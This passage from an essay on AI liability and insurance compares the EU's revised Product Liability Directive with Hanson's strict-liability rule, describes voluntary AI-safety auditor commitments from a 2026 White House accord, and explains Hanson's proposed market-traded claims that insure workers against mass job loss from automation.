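The European Union has gone further on strict liability. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, and applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. People injured by a defective product don't have to prove carelessness, and courts can presume a defect if the technology makes one too hard to prove. The directive still requires a proven or presumed defect, whereas Hanson's rule requires a harm that somebody had a duty to avoid, caused through an AI that showed at least one of the eight signs. The directive also provides no punitive damages for near misses and doesn't require AI developers to buy insurance.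 The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but dropped it in 2025 after governments failed to agree.

Insurers are pulling back from AI, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen 2026). This is a practical problem for Hanson and McCluskey, because if the law required a policy that nobody would sell, only developers rich enough to insure themselves could continue. An insurer's refusal doesn't prove that AI is very dangerous, since insurers also avoid risks they can't estimate.

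### Auditors and insurers

The US government has so far relied on voluntary promises about AI safety. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord at the White House in September 2026 that President Trump called "morally binding". In December they agreed on the first deadlines (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

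The accord sets no deadline for the auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complained of a giant loophole and asked who would audit the auditors, though her own company sells such assessments.

An auditor can look for problems before anyone is hurt, which a court can't do. But the company chooses and pays its auditor, and under the accord the auditor owes nobody compensation if it misses something. An insurer would lose its own money, so it has a stronger reason to be strict. The two could work together, because an insurer needs somebody to inspect the system before it can set a price, and an independent auditor might find near misses that the company would prefer to hide.

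### Insurance against mass job loss

Hanson has also long proposed insurance against a less violent disaster, in which machines suddenly take most jobs. He would first define the event precisely, for example as a fall in the labour force participation rate from above 35% to below 10% in less than ten years, before some fixed date.

A financial firm would then split shares in a broad fund of stocks, bonds and property into two claims. One becomes a full share if the event happens by the date, and the other if it doesn't. Workers would buy the first kind and investors the second. Suppose a share costs $100, and the two claims sell for $5 and $95. A worker who spends $2,000 gets 400 claims, which would turn into $40,000 of shares at today's prices if the jobs disappeared. If the jobs remain, investors get a $100 share for $95. The prices also give a rough public forecast, in this case a 5% chance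 of mass job loss.

The firm already holds the shares, so no insurer has to raise the money when millions of people claim at once. But the shares must still be worth something afterwards, and a reader of *Foom Liability* doubted that markets would remain solvent and liquid in such a strange future.

Hanson estimated that a worker with a $30,000 job could insure against a 1% annual risk for about $300 a year. That premium would cover only one year's wages. To replace the income permanently at a 5% return, the worker would need a payout of $600,000, which would cost about $6,000 a year to insure. One year's wages might be enough if the payout were invested and grew as fast as Hanson expects an AI economy to grow.

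Economists usually argue that the winners from new technology gain more than the losers lose, but the economist Roger Myerson (2026) points out in *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* that the winners may never compensate the losers. Workers who already owned Hanson's claims wouldn't need a new political bargain to get paid. Those with no money to spare would still need someone to buy the claims for them. Hanson suggested that technology companies could do this for their employees and cities for their residents.

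The event would need a better definition. If participation fell to 15%, or took twelve years to fall below 10%, the claims would pay nothing. The rate also counts unemployed people who are looking for work, so millions could lose their jobs without triggering a payment as long as they kept looking.
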